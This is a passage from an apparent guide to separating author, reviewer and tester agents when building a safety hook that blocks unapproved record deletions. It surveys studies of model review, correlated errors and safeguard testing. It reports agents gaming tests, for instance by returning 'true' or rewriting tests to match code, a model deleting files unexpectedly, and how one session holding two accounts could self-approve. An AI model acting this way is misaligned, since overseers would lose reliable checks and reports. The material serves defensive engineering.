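Two further settings cover changes made after the review. One cancels an approval when new commits arrive, and the other requires approval of the final version from someone other than the last person to push. If both are off, the author could add a mistake to a correct handler after a reviewer has approved it.

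GitHub checks that a pull request's author and approver are different accounts, but a session that can read the credentials of two accounts can open a pull request with one and approve it with the other. Each role therefore needs its own account, with credentials that the other sessions cannot read. A reviewer agent needs only read access, which lets it comment but does not let its approval count towards the required approvals. No agent's account should have permission to change or bypass the protection settings.

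If every session instead works under one engineer's account, the history will list that engineer as the author of everything. *Soei* (2026), a paper on recording the work of multiple coding agents, proposes that a record should identify the agent, session and model behind each version of a file, and whose instruction the agent followed. The record should also show whether the evidence for a change is newer than the change. This matters for handlers because a test report on the first version is not evidence that the second version works. In the paper's collection of coding sessions, about one in four episodes that changed code ended without verification, although a person was present at the end of each one.

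### Longer instructions for each role

Permissions take some effort to set up, so a company may prefer to write detailed procedures for its agents. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, tested whether such procedures improve an agent's work. They drew on 321 publications to design a framework for organisations made up of agents. They condensed its central procedure into about 5,200 characters and added this text before each task they gave to an otherwise unchanged agent. The tasks came from a benchmark of 75 cases in healthcare administration, such as preparing a request for an insurer to authorise treatment in advance.

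The experiment did not separate any roles. It also left out the framework's human approvals and its enforced policies, so it shows only what a governance text does to an agent. Results varied a good deal between models and kinds of task:

| Model | Kind of task | Solved without the procedure | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prior authorisation | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prior authorisation | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
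| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prior authorisation | 7 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Care management | 6 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters) | Prior authorisation and insurers' reviews of care | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gained on prior authorisation but lost about a quarter of a point, on a scale from 0 to 1, on insurers' reviews of care. Qwen3.6 solved 4 of 20 tasks when given a single sentence telling it to re-read everything it wrote and confirm that it had been saved, which was better than it did with the whole procedure. With so few tasks, that difference could easily be chance. Johnson and Naimi suspect that a long procedure takes up limited capacity that a weaker model needs for the task. A shortened procedure recovered most of the lost score, which fits that explanation.

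Instructions about the particular case worked better than general ones. Opus 4.8 solved 12 of 25 prior-authorisation tasks without case-specific facts, and 17 when it also received a description of what a finished request had to contain, based on that case's own policy. The researchers had refined those descriptions on the same 25 tasks, so part of the gain may not carry over to new ones. This suggests that a tester agent would benefit more from the manager's list of decided cases, including the one about merges, than from several pages on how to test carefully.

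One finding relevant to reviewer instructions comes from cases where a software tool recommended submitting a request that should not have gone ahead. One model always overrode the tool, and another always followed it. Giving permission to override the tool made no difference. Rewriting an instruction that had pushed the agent to complete every case did help. Under the new wording, refusing, asking for more information and escalating all counted as completing the case. This fully corrected one persistent failure and partly corrected another. The evidence is thin, but a reviewer's instructions could easily create the same pressure if they describe the job as getting the handler ready for release.

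*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (Kwon, 2026) provides rare evidence from safety tooling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed five permission and governance modules from open-source agent projects, including one that decides whether an agent's tools are read-only. It reviewed them twice, once under a structured protocol with four headings and a second pass to challenge its own findings, and once with a short request to find all design and security defects. It fully identified two of the eight defects that a human tester had recorded when it followed the protocol, and none when it was given the short request.

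The advantage almost disappeared when Kwon repeated the comparison in separate sessions with blind scoring. The protocol scored 6 out of 24 and the short request scored 5. In a further test with 184 runs, the structured prompt did no better than a one-sentence prompt, and the choice of model mattered more.

### Errors that arise between agents

Dividing the work also creates errors that a single agent would not make. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, describes six ways a group of agents under one organisation can fail. It illustrates the failures with invented examples and does not measure how often they happen.

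Information can get lost when one agent hands work to another. In one example, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge causes a second blackout. Similarly, an author agent could report that "deletions now need approval" when only delete_record does, and a tester that reads this summary might assume that merges need approval too. It is safer to hand over the rule and the files themselves than a summary. Arnold likewise has agents reach joint decisions through a sequence of written documents instead of a group discussion.

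Agents also tend to accept what other agents give them. If the author lists the tools that remove records but leaves out merge_records, a reviewer and tester that both work from that list will miss it too. Each agent should therefore check the tools' documentation itself, even though this repeats work.

A related failure is conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors until the group seems certain of something no agent had good grounds to believe. Reid and colleagues expect this to be more likely when no agent is assigned to criticise, and they warn that it affects even a vote if agents can see how the others voted. In the customer example, the author might write "all removal tools covered", the reviewer might agree, and the tester might cite the review. Whoever decides whether to ship then sees three agreeing reports that all rest on one unverified claim. To prevent this,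 the reviewer and the tester can submit their reports before either sees the other's.

Agents that run on the same or similar models can make correlated errors, which Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse. Neither separate reports nor permissions protect against these errors.

An author agent should still be able to dispute a reported failure. In Sion and April's experiment, the builder could reject a reported failure that contradicted the specification. In one run, it left its code unchanged and replied that the failures came from the way the test program called the tests. It was right, because the researchers' test program had been running many valid tests incorrectly.

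### What the division costs

Sion and April also found that a separate verifier used about 67,000 to 126,000 tokens (the word fragments by which suppliers bill a model's work) for each run on a small service, depending on how thorough it was. This was in addition to the tokens the builder had used. The expense is probably minor for a handler that guards a live customer database, but it would add up if a company ran a verifier on every small edit by every agent.

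False alarms may block correct programs as well as use more tokens. All the builder's final programs in the experiment were correct, but requiring them to pass every one of the verifier's tests would have blocked 14 of the 15 programs under the most thorough arrangement. The faulty test program caused 6 of these blocks, and the other 8 remained after the researchers corrected it. The builder's own tests would have blocked none, but they also missed more of the faults that the researchers planted. Each false alarm sends the work back to the author, which adds calls and delays the release. Without a limit, an author and a tester that interpret the rule differently could repeat this cycle indefinitely. The experiment allowed at most three such rounds, and Arnold also sets hard limits on repeated repairs.

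More agents also mean more coordination. Johnson and Naimi conclude from the literature, without testing it themselves, that groups of three to seven agents do better than groups of ten or more. Arnold's ten personas exceed that range, whereas the customer-records handler needs only three development agents and a coordinator.

Dividing the work also makes it harder to tell who should answer for a mistake. If one engineer writes a handler that misses merges, everyone knows whom to ask. With several agents, the engineer who set up the author may have relied on the reviewer, and the engineer who set up the reviewer may have relied on the tests. *A Research Roadmap for Augmenting Software Engineering Processes and Software Products* (2025) cites guidelines under which at least one human must be "accountable" for any task for which a multi-agent system is "responsible". Naming that person is not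 enough unless they also have the time and authority to stop a release.

The coordinator is a single point of failure. Reid and colleagues point out that specialised agents generally cannot see the whole task, so a coordinator's mistake affects all of them. Suppose the coordinator shortens the rule to "calls to delete_record need approval" when it assigns the work. Merges will then go through without approval, even if the author, reviewer and tester all do their jobs perfectly. The coordinator might also skip the review or send the reviewer an old version of the handler.

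A plain script avoids much of this because it runs the steps for a handler in a fixed order. It can pass on the manager's original wording, start the reviewer and tester on the same version of the files, and stop if a report is missing. Arnold's workflow is deterministic in this way, with five fixed phases. If the script breaks, no change reaches the live system until someone repairs it. Blocking changes is usually the right way to handle a failure, but it also delays urgent corrections, and the old handler that misses merge_records stays in use in the meantime.

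## How much a second model's review adds

If the company adds a second agent to review the customer-records handler, the benefit depends on how many faults each reviewer misses and how often they miss the same ones. Two reviewers that each miss one fault in five would together miss one in twenty-five if their misses were independent, but still one in five if they always missed the same faults.

The measurements below come from ordinary code, documents, exam questions and medical images, not from reviews of handlers.

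### The joint miss rate

Let $p$ be the share of faults that the first reviewer misses and $q$ the share that the second misses. Let $r$ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if a miss by one reviewer doesn't change the odds of a miss by the other, and 1 if both miss exactly the same faults. The share of faults that both miss is

$pq + r\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$

The product $pq$ is the joint miss rate if the two reviewers are independent. The square root is the product of their standard deviations. Multiplying it by $r$ gives the covariance, the amount correlation adds to the joint miss rate. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, $pq$ is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16.

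| Error correlation $r$ | Calculation | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 + 0 × 0.16 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.04 + 1 × 0.16 | 20% |

Some of this correlation arises because some faults are harder to catch than others. Suppose every reviewer catches the easier half of all faults, and each independently misses 40% of the harder half. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all faults, but two reviewers both miss 8%, rather than the 4% expected if their misses were uncorrelated, so $r$ is 0.25. Even reviewers from two unrelated suppliers could therefore show a positive correlation.

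When the miss rates differ, $r$ cannot reach 1. If one reviewer misses 20% of problems and another misses 40%, the problems that both miss can make up at most 20% of the total, so $r$ can be at most about 0.61.

### Why reviewers miss the same faults

Two sessions of the same model share the same weights. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measured how much this matters on questions about medical images. Six models judged answers known to be wrong, in fresh sessions and without being told which model had written each answer. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easy each error was to accept. At those odds, a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

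A reviewer from another model family is usually a better choice. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Models improved results more when checking answers from another family than when checking their own or those of another model in their own family. The benefit was smaller when the two models' answers were more similar. The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 models, for example, used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers.

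Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 7 percentage points on the second leaderboard and 2 on HELM, so most of the agreement remains after switching suppliers.

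Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend. A company that picks the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore get two models whose errors are unusually correlated.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is different from the formula's $r$, which depends on how often both are wrong. Shared wrong answers are a separate problem because two reviewers that make the same mistake appear to confirm each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

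Reviewers can also share context, meaning the conversation, summaries and files that they read. The riskiest part is probably the author agent's own explanation. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) quotes a warning from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI agents involved in an attack on the company Hugging Face, and found that the model would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR observed this during real safety work but did not quantify it. An author agent's summary of its handler could have the same effect on an AI or human reviewer.

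The last source of correlation is that both reviewers work from the same requirement. If nobody has told either reviewer that a merge counts as a deletion, both can conclude that the first handler complies with the rule, even if they are different models.

### An experiment with 900 reviews

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a second review should come from the same model or a different one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, the same model then planted five errors in each piece, for a total of 150. Each piece had one error of each of five types, which ranged from false facts to missing functionality.

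Song compared ten ways of reviewing the pieces. Four used Opus 4.6:

- in the session that had written the piece;
- in that session again, as a second pass;
- as a sub-agent that also received the original request;
- in a fresh session that received only the finished piece.

The other six methods used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request. Each method reviewed every piece three times, for 900 sessions in total. A program then matched the findings to the planted errors.

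A single review found 20% to 40% of the errors on average, depending on the method. Song scored the methods by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. Opus 4.6 scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that had written the piece, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second pass in the same conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a fresh session. A fresh session is still an easy precaution, but this experiment gives little evidence that it finds more errors than a single review in the original session.

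Song found the clearest difference when combining reviews in pairs. One fresh Opus review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh Opus reviews found 64 (42.7%). The gain of 14 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple comparisons). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces with complete data, they found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. The company might do about as well by using the stronger reviewer twice. Opus was also inconsistent, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three fresh runs. Any pair of those runs includes one that found at most 37, whereas the GPT-5.4 run found 64, and this may explain part of the 14-point gain.

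Song does not report $r$, but the counts for the mixed pair are enough to calculate it. Opus missed 62.7% of the errors, GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%, and both missed 43.3%. Independent reviewers with these miss rates would both have missed 35.9% of the errors, so $r$ is about 0.31. GPT-5.4 caught 29 of the 94 errors that Opus had missed, while an independent reviewer with the same overall success rate would have caught about 40.

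Depending on the method, 65% to 79% of the reviewers' findings matched no planted error, although some of these may have been real faults that Song had not planted. About 9% of the outside models' unmatched findings seemed to come from gaps in the models' knowledge, and most of these claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. An outside reviewer could similarly reject the onFailure setting in a Claude Code handler because its training data predates that setting.

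There are several reasons to expect less than a 14-point gain in practice:

- The records of the same-model reviews contain no raw model output. In one run, 92% of the finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song excluded that run, but could not verify the remaining same-model records.
- Nobody checked the matching program by hand. It compares findings with Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 fresh Opus reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have given Opus too little credit.
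- When Song repeated the comparison on another researcher group's public data, the mixed pair did only 0.5 percentage points better, which is indistinguishable from no difference.
- The study has a single author, and none of the 30 pieces was a safety handler.

Results also varied with the type of work. On code, a fresh Opus review had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (40.7% against 37.2%), but on the tutorials GPT-5.4 had the higher F1 (42.1% against 24.5%). Song did not test these differences for significance. A handler is code, but reviewing it also means reading a rule and tool documentation, so it is unclear which result applies.

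### A weaker reviewer can do harm

The order of the two models can matter as much as the choice of pair. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, and a reviewer returned either the same program or a corrected version without running any code. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

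| Author | No review | Reviewed by Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's programs, it fixed 3 and broke 13. It improved its own drafts considerably, so a review by the same model can help. Opus improved those drafts further, but Opus working alone still did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with an Opus review, at about half the cost ($0.23 per task against $0.44). On this evidence, a company should assign the writing to its stronger model before deciding who reviews it.

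The damage occurred because the reviewer's version replaced the draft. A reviewer agent without write access can't break a handler this way, but it can still persuade the author to make a bad change.

Weak reviewers can also approve too much. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models check solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three checkers, marked nearly every solution as correct and could not find the errors in stronger models' work. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's solutions, so self-review was probably not the only cause.

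### Reviewers that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested whether models review code reliably when they are given the requirement. They used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. Five models, which could not run the code, read the requirement and one solution and judged whether the solution met the requirement.

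The models often rejected correct code. When asked only for a yes or no, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26% of correct programs on one benchmark and 59% on another, while accepting only 2% and 7% of faulty ones. On the second benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 36% of correct programs when asked for a yes or no, 74% when it also had to explain its answer, and 88% when it also had to propose a fix. These models are old, and current ones may well do better, but prompts that ask for explanations and fixes are still common in code review.

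Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for 4,190 wrongful rejections. In 48% of them, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an example that would fail. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. For example, a reviewer of the customer-records handler might insist that two employees approve each deletion, although the rule requires only one.

A second reviewer makes this problem worse if either reviewer can send a handler back. If each wrongly rejects 20% of correct handlers, at least one rejects 36% when their errors are independent, 28% when the correlation $r$ between their errors is 0.5, and 20% when $r$ is 1. Two reviewers whose errors are more independent therefore raise more false alarms as well as catching more faults.

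A reviewer can also reject faulty code for the wrong reason. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a program, it identified the type of bug in only 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. A reviewer could reject the first customer-records handler after correctly finding that it crashes on malformed requests. The author would fix the crash, but merges would still go through.

To reduce wrongful rejections, Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the reviewer's proposed fix on a set of tests. They overturned the reviewer's rejection if both versions passed and behaved alike, or if the original passed and the fix failed. On average, this cut wrongful rejections from 55% to 16% on one benchmark and from 69% to 29% on another, but wrongful acceptances rose slightly in most cases.

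When the code under review is a safeguard, this filter can overturn a correct objection if the tests don't cover it. Suppose a reviewer correctly objects that the handler ignores merge_records and supplies a fix. If no test calls merge_records, the old and new handlers will produce the same test results, and the filter will overturn the objection. A rejection of a handler that protects live data should therefore stand until someone has tested the specific action the reviewer named.

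### Checking code against itself

Zietsman (2026) argues that adding AI reviewers is circular without an external specification. One agent interprets a vague request and writes code. The reviewer sees the code but no independent statement of what it should do, so it can only check whether the code is internally consistent. If both models learned from similar data, the reviewer is also likely to accept the first agent's interpretation. A reviewer from another model family is less likely to share the same assumptions, but it still has no record of what the company wanted.

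Zietsman instead proposes an executable specification, a set of examples that a program can run. For the customer database, one example might be "given two records and no approval, when an agent merges them, the call must fail". An AI reviewer would then focus on what the examples don't settle, such as whether the code fits the design of the wider system.

Three small experiments support part of the argument. In the first, Claude reviewed five functions with textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and found every bug in all five runs without a specification, so review can be useful without one. The later experiments used code that was wrong only under a particular industry's conventions. At first, comments in the code stated those conventions, which accidentally gave the reviewer a specification, so Zietsman had to remove the comments.

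In the third experiment, four models each reviewed five such functions five times. All four always found a bug in an electricity bill, but none ever found a violation of a rule about which medical codes may serve as a main diagnosis. Gemini always caught a bug that swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, while Claude confidently described the wrong figures as correct in all five runs. A different model helps when it has relevant knowledge that the first one lacks. The written examples caught all the bugs, as expected, since they targeted exactly those bugs.

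Song's results seem to count against the argument, because withholding the original request did not make the outside reviewers noticeably worse. GPT-5.4's F1 was 32.3% with the request and 32.1% without it. Without the request, F1 rose from 26.8% to 29.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 24.0% to 27.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as zero. Song suggests that reviewers who see the request may check off its items and overlook other faults, but did not test this explanation or whether the differences were statistically significant.

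This is a weak test of Zietsman's claim, because a reviewer can often spot a false fact or a contradiction without knowing what the user asked for. The request should help most with finding missing functionality, but the outside reviewers that had the request found only 14% to 21% of those errors, and a fresh Opus session without it found 19%. Song does not report whether the requests mentioned the missing functions. If they didn't, seeing the request could not have helped.

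The two sets of results are compatible if a specification helps only with faults that it describes. In that case, "circular" is too strong a word for crashes and textbook bugs, but it fits a company's private decisions quite well, because no model can have learned from public data that, for example, this company counts a merge as a deletion.

### Which reviewer could notice merge_records

A reviewer's chance of noticing the gap depends first on what it can read.

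| The reviewer has | What it can work out |
|---|---|
| The handler alone | The handler checks only delete_record. Other tools might remove records, but the reviewer doesn't know of any. |
| The handler and the rule | The rule covers every deletion, so the reviewer has more reason to ask about other tools. |
| The above and a list of tool names | A tool called merge_records exists and might remove a record. |
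| The above and the tools' documentation | A merge removes one of the two records. Whether the company counts this as a deletion is still open. |
| The above and the manager's decided cases | A merge needs an employee's approval, so the handler breaks the rule. |

When the reviewers see only the handler, or the handler and the rule, a second model adds very little. If each reviewer misses the gap 95% of the time, both will miss it about 90% of the time even if they are independent. A second model helps most when the reviewers also have the tool names or documentation but not the manager's decision, because one model may treat a merge as an edit while another recognises it as a removal. When they also have the decided cases, one competent reviewer should usually be enough, and the second mainly guards against carelessness.

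It therefore makes sense to give the first reviewer the tools' documentation and the manager's decisions before paying for a second reviewer. If the company adds one, it should choose a strong model, preferably from another model family.

A company can also give the second reviewer a different task. In a small security audit, Song had three models examine two code libraries from the perspectives of an attacker, a defender and a system designer. The findings overlapped by 23% on average when only the perspective changed, and by 15% when only the model changed. Nobody checked whether the findings were real, but the result suggests that even a company with a single supplier can get some variety in findings by changing the perspective. For example, one reviewer could read the handler line by line for faults, while the other goes through the list of tools and checks whether the handler stops each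 one that can remove a record.

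## Testing whether a safeguard stops what it should

Suppose the author agent and the tester agent both work from the same list of the customer-service agent's tools, and the list leaves out merge_records. The tester writes three tests for the first handler, checking that it blocks an unapproved deletion, allows an approved deletion, and allows a look-up. All three pass, but the customer-service agent can still remove a customer's record by merging it into another.

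Most public evidence on testing safeguards comes from one project's documentation and one security company's accounts of its own practice. The studies of how accurately agents report their results cover ordinary programming and review tasks.

### What line coverage leaves out

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. The tests give the first handler 100% line coverage. The unapproved deletion test runs every line up to and including the one that blocks the call, and the look-up test runs the last line, which lets calls through. Together with the approved deletion test, they also cover every branch.

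The fault in this handler is a missing condition, which coverage can't reveal because it measures only whether tests run the existing lines. Coverage also doesn't show whether a test checks the result. A test that calls the handler and ignores the result covers as many lines as one that fails unless the exit code is 2. Low coverage is still a useful warning because it points to code that no test has run.

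Edmonds Commerce requires 95% test coverage for its hooks daemon and applies the same standard to handlers that users write. The project has 7,650 tests for 72 handlers, or more than 100 per handler, though some presumably test the daemon itself. That is a lot of testing for a small free project, and it should catch many changes that break existing behavior.

These figures don't show how many dangerous commands get past the handlers. One handler blocks "git push --force", which overwrites shared history. Git does the same if a plus sign precedes the branch name, as in "git push origin +main". The project's summary of its handlers doesn't list that form, and test coverage could be 95% whether or not the handler catches it. The remaining 5% may matter too, since error handling is often the hardest code to test and affects whether a handler fails open.

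### Cases in pairs

To find the merge, the tester needs a list of tools from a source other than the author. A script can export one from the harness. The tester then reads each tool's documentation, asks the manager about unclear cases, and writes two tests for each forbidden action. One test is the forbidden action, and the other is a permitted action as similar to it as possible.

| Must stop | Must go through |
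|---|---|
| Deleting a live record without approval | Deleting the same record with approval |
| Merging two live records without approval | Merging them with approval for the record that disappears |
| Deleting record 18 with an approval for record 17 | Deleting record 17 with that approval |
| A second removal with an approval already used | The first removal with that approval |
| An unapproved merge in the live database | The same merge in the test database |

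The suite needs both columns of tests, because a handler that blocks everything would pass every test in the left column and one that does nothing would pass every test in the right. The script should also fail the whole suite if any tool on the exported list has no test, so that tools the company adds later don't go untested.

The expected results have to come from the cases the manager has already decided. To save time, a tester agent might instead run the handler and record whatever it returns as the right answer. With the first handler, that would produce a test that passes only if unapproved merges go through.

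### Removing conditions on purpose

Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect faults in the handler. A program makes one small change to the handler, such as deleting a condition, and runs the whole suite. The suite catches the change if any test fails. If every test passes, someone could later make the same change without the tests detecting it. The program then restores the handler and tries the next change. The mutation score is the number of changes caught divided by the number tried, excluding changes that cannot affect a verdict, such as a reworded error message.

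Here are eight changes to the corrected handler, which denies by default, and what the three original tests make of them.

| Change to the handler | Caught? | Test that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore whether a removal has approval | Yes | Unapproved deletion must stop |
| Forget the list of safe tools | Yes | Look-up must go through |
| Block removals even with approval | Yes | Approved deletion must go through |
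| Take merge_records off the list of removal tools | No | Approved merge must go through |
| Accept an approval that someone has already used | No | Second removal must stop |
| Allow tools that nobody has classified | No | Call to an unlisted tool must stop |
| Treat the test database like the live one | No | Unapproved deletion in the test database must go through |
| Allow the call after an error | No | Malformed request must stop |

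The suite catches 3 of the 8 changes, a score of 37.5%. Adding the five missing tests raises the score to 100%. The fourth change shows why the suite should also test permitted actions. With that change, the handler would still block unapproved merges, as it does any unlisted tool, so only a test with an approved merge would detect the change.

However, the three original tests get a perfect mutation score on the flawed first handler, because each change to the handler makes a test fail. Requiring approval for every tool stops the look-up, blocking approved deletions stops the approved deletion, and returning 0 instead of 2 from the blocking line lets the unapproved deletion through. The score misses the fact that merges are unguarded, because mutation testing can only alter conditions that someone has written. The company therefore needs the full list of cases before the score means much.

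### Replaying an incident

An incident provides a case that the team may not have thought of. StrongDM's *The Principles*, a page of guidelines from a company that makes security software, lists incident replays among the material that a team can feed to its agents. For a handler, a replay has four steps:

1. Extract the agent's tool calls from the log, in order, together with the settings that applied at the time.
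2. Run them on a copy of the system with the old handler. The harmful action must succeed again.
3. Run them with the new handler. The harmful action must now stop.
4. Add variations, such as the same removal through a different tool.

The second step, which teams may be tempted to skip, checks that the replay reproduces the original fault. *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), an essay by a member of the StrongDM team, calls for proof that the fault occurs before the change and not after it. If the old handler blocks the replayed action, the replay is missing something, quite possibly a setting. For example, a statement on the weblog of the programmer Willison (2026) describes a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files, most often when people ran Codex with full access and no sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach. A replay inside a sandbox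 might not reproduce the deletions.

The variations matter because a replay tests only what went wrong last time. Replaying Eisele's session, for example, would not have shown that shell commands could still bypass his corrected hook.

### Loading the handler and breaking it

These tests can pass even if the handler isn't listed in the settings, so the company should try again to delete a dummy record after every release.

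Edmonds Commerce provides a command that confirms that a project's own handlers load, and a sample event that users can send through the forwarding script. The sample is a harmless shell command, and the expected answer is "allow". Getting that answer confirms that events reach the daemon, but a daemon with no handlers loaded might well give the same answer, so users should also send an event that must be blocked. The daemon shuts down after ten minutes without activity and restarts at the next event, so the first call after a quiet period deserves its own test.

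To find out whether a safeguard fails closed, the tester breaks one thing at a time on a copy of the system, has the agent attempt an unapproved removal, and looks in the database to see whether the record is still there. Useful faults include:

- a malformed request;
- a machine without the programming language that the handler needs;
- an approval system that returns an error, or responds so slowly that the handler times out;
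- a handler process that the tester kills halfway through its check.

A malformed request and an error from the approval system test the handler's own catch-all, while the other faults test Claude Code's onFailure setting.

Testers need to check the database as well as the handler's log. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from a gate that prevents the rejected action. A log entry reading "denied" could appear in either case. If the hooks daemon fails to start, its status line displays "DAEMON FAILED", which helps a person watching the screen. An unattended agent might carry on for hours, so the tester still has to find out what happens to its calls while the daemon is down.

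### What 300 clean trials support

Suppose the handler stops all of 300 forbidden actions. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. If each trial has a probability $p$ of a miss and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$(1-p)^n = 0.05$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and therefore

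$p \approx 3/n$

If a safeguard has no misses in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the governed agent attempted 200 unapproved removals a month, a 1% miss rate would mean two lost records a month. A single miss in the 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the author then repairs the handler, the count restarts from zero because the earlier trials tested a different program.

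The bound applies only to actions like the ones in the trials. Suppose all 300 trials are deletions, but a tenth of the unapproved removals in real use are merges. The first handler stops all of the deletions but none of the merges, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% while the real miss rate is 10%. Running more deletion trials would lower the bound without changing the real miss rate.

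A large number of tests can also provide little evidence if the tests aren't independent. When the handler is a fixed script, three hundred deletion requests that differ only in the record number show little more than one would, because the script treats them all alike. Repeated tests are more informative when the requests differ in ways that could affect the verdict, or when the handler consults a language model whose answer can vary.

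Drawing the trials at random from real logs helps, but rare actions may not turn up. If merges make up 1% of removals, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none. Merges may also become more common than they were in old logs, because an agent that could delete records freely had little reason to merge them but may try to once a handler blocks its deletions. Testing each kind of removal separately and giving each its own bound is safer.

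### Scenarios the author cannot see

StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can access which computer systems, has an unusual way of producing many realistic trials. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes how he and two colleagues set up a team in July 2025 on the principle that no human writes or reviews code. The agents soon took shortcuts. They could pass a narrow test with code that just returned "true", and they could rewrite a test to match the code if both were in the same codebase.

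To solve this, the team uses scenarios, which describe how a user gets something done from start to finish and are often stored outside the codebase. A language model judges the results. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of all observed attempts that would probably satisfy the user. To run scenarios safely, the team built imitations of six outside services, including Slack and the login service Okta. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these "digital twins", including failures too dangerous to try on the real services.

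Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, writes in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that he was surprised anyone would build security software from unreviewed model code. He compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside team, which is expensive but very effective. As he understood it, a coding agent built each twin of a service from that service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the twins, aimed for full compatibility with the popular programs that developers use to connect to the real service. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team also compares each twin with the live service until it stops finding differences.

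A company could test the customer-records handler in a similar way:

1. The manager writes scenarios and stores them where the author agent can't read them. In one, a customer has ended up with two accounts and asks for just one. No scenario names a tool.
2. The governed agent works through each scenario on a copy of the database filled with invented customers, with the handler in force.
3. A script compares the database before and after. If a record has disappeared without a matching approval, the handler has missed a block, whichever tool removed the record.
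4. The author receives the call that got through, but not the scenario.

This test has a good chance of finding the merge because neither the scenario nor the comparison depends on a list of tools. It would also catch any other tool that unexpectedly removed records. It needs at least one scenario that leads the agent to merge something.

Hidden scenarios lose some of their value with use. StrongDM's loop runs until the hidden scenarios pass, so each failed round gives the author some information about them. The company could set a few aside and run them only once, just before release.

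McCarthy gives figures for the speed of testing but no defect rate, so his account shows that a team can work this way but not that the results are as good as with human review. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to a model's weights, which people judge only by the model's behaviour and never read. Treating a dozen-line handler this way gives up easily obtained evidence, since someone familiar with the tools could read it in a minute and see that it refers only to delete_record.

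### Builders and inspectors with the same blind spots

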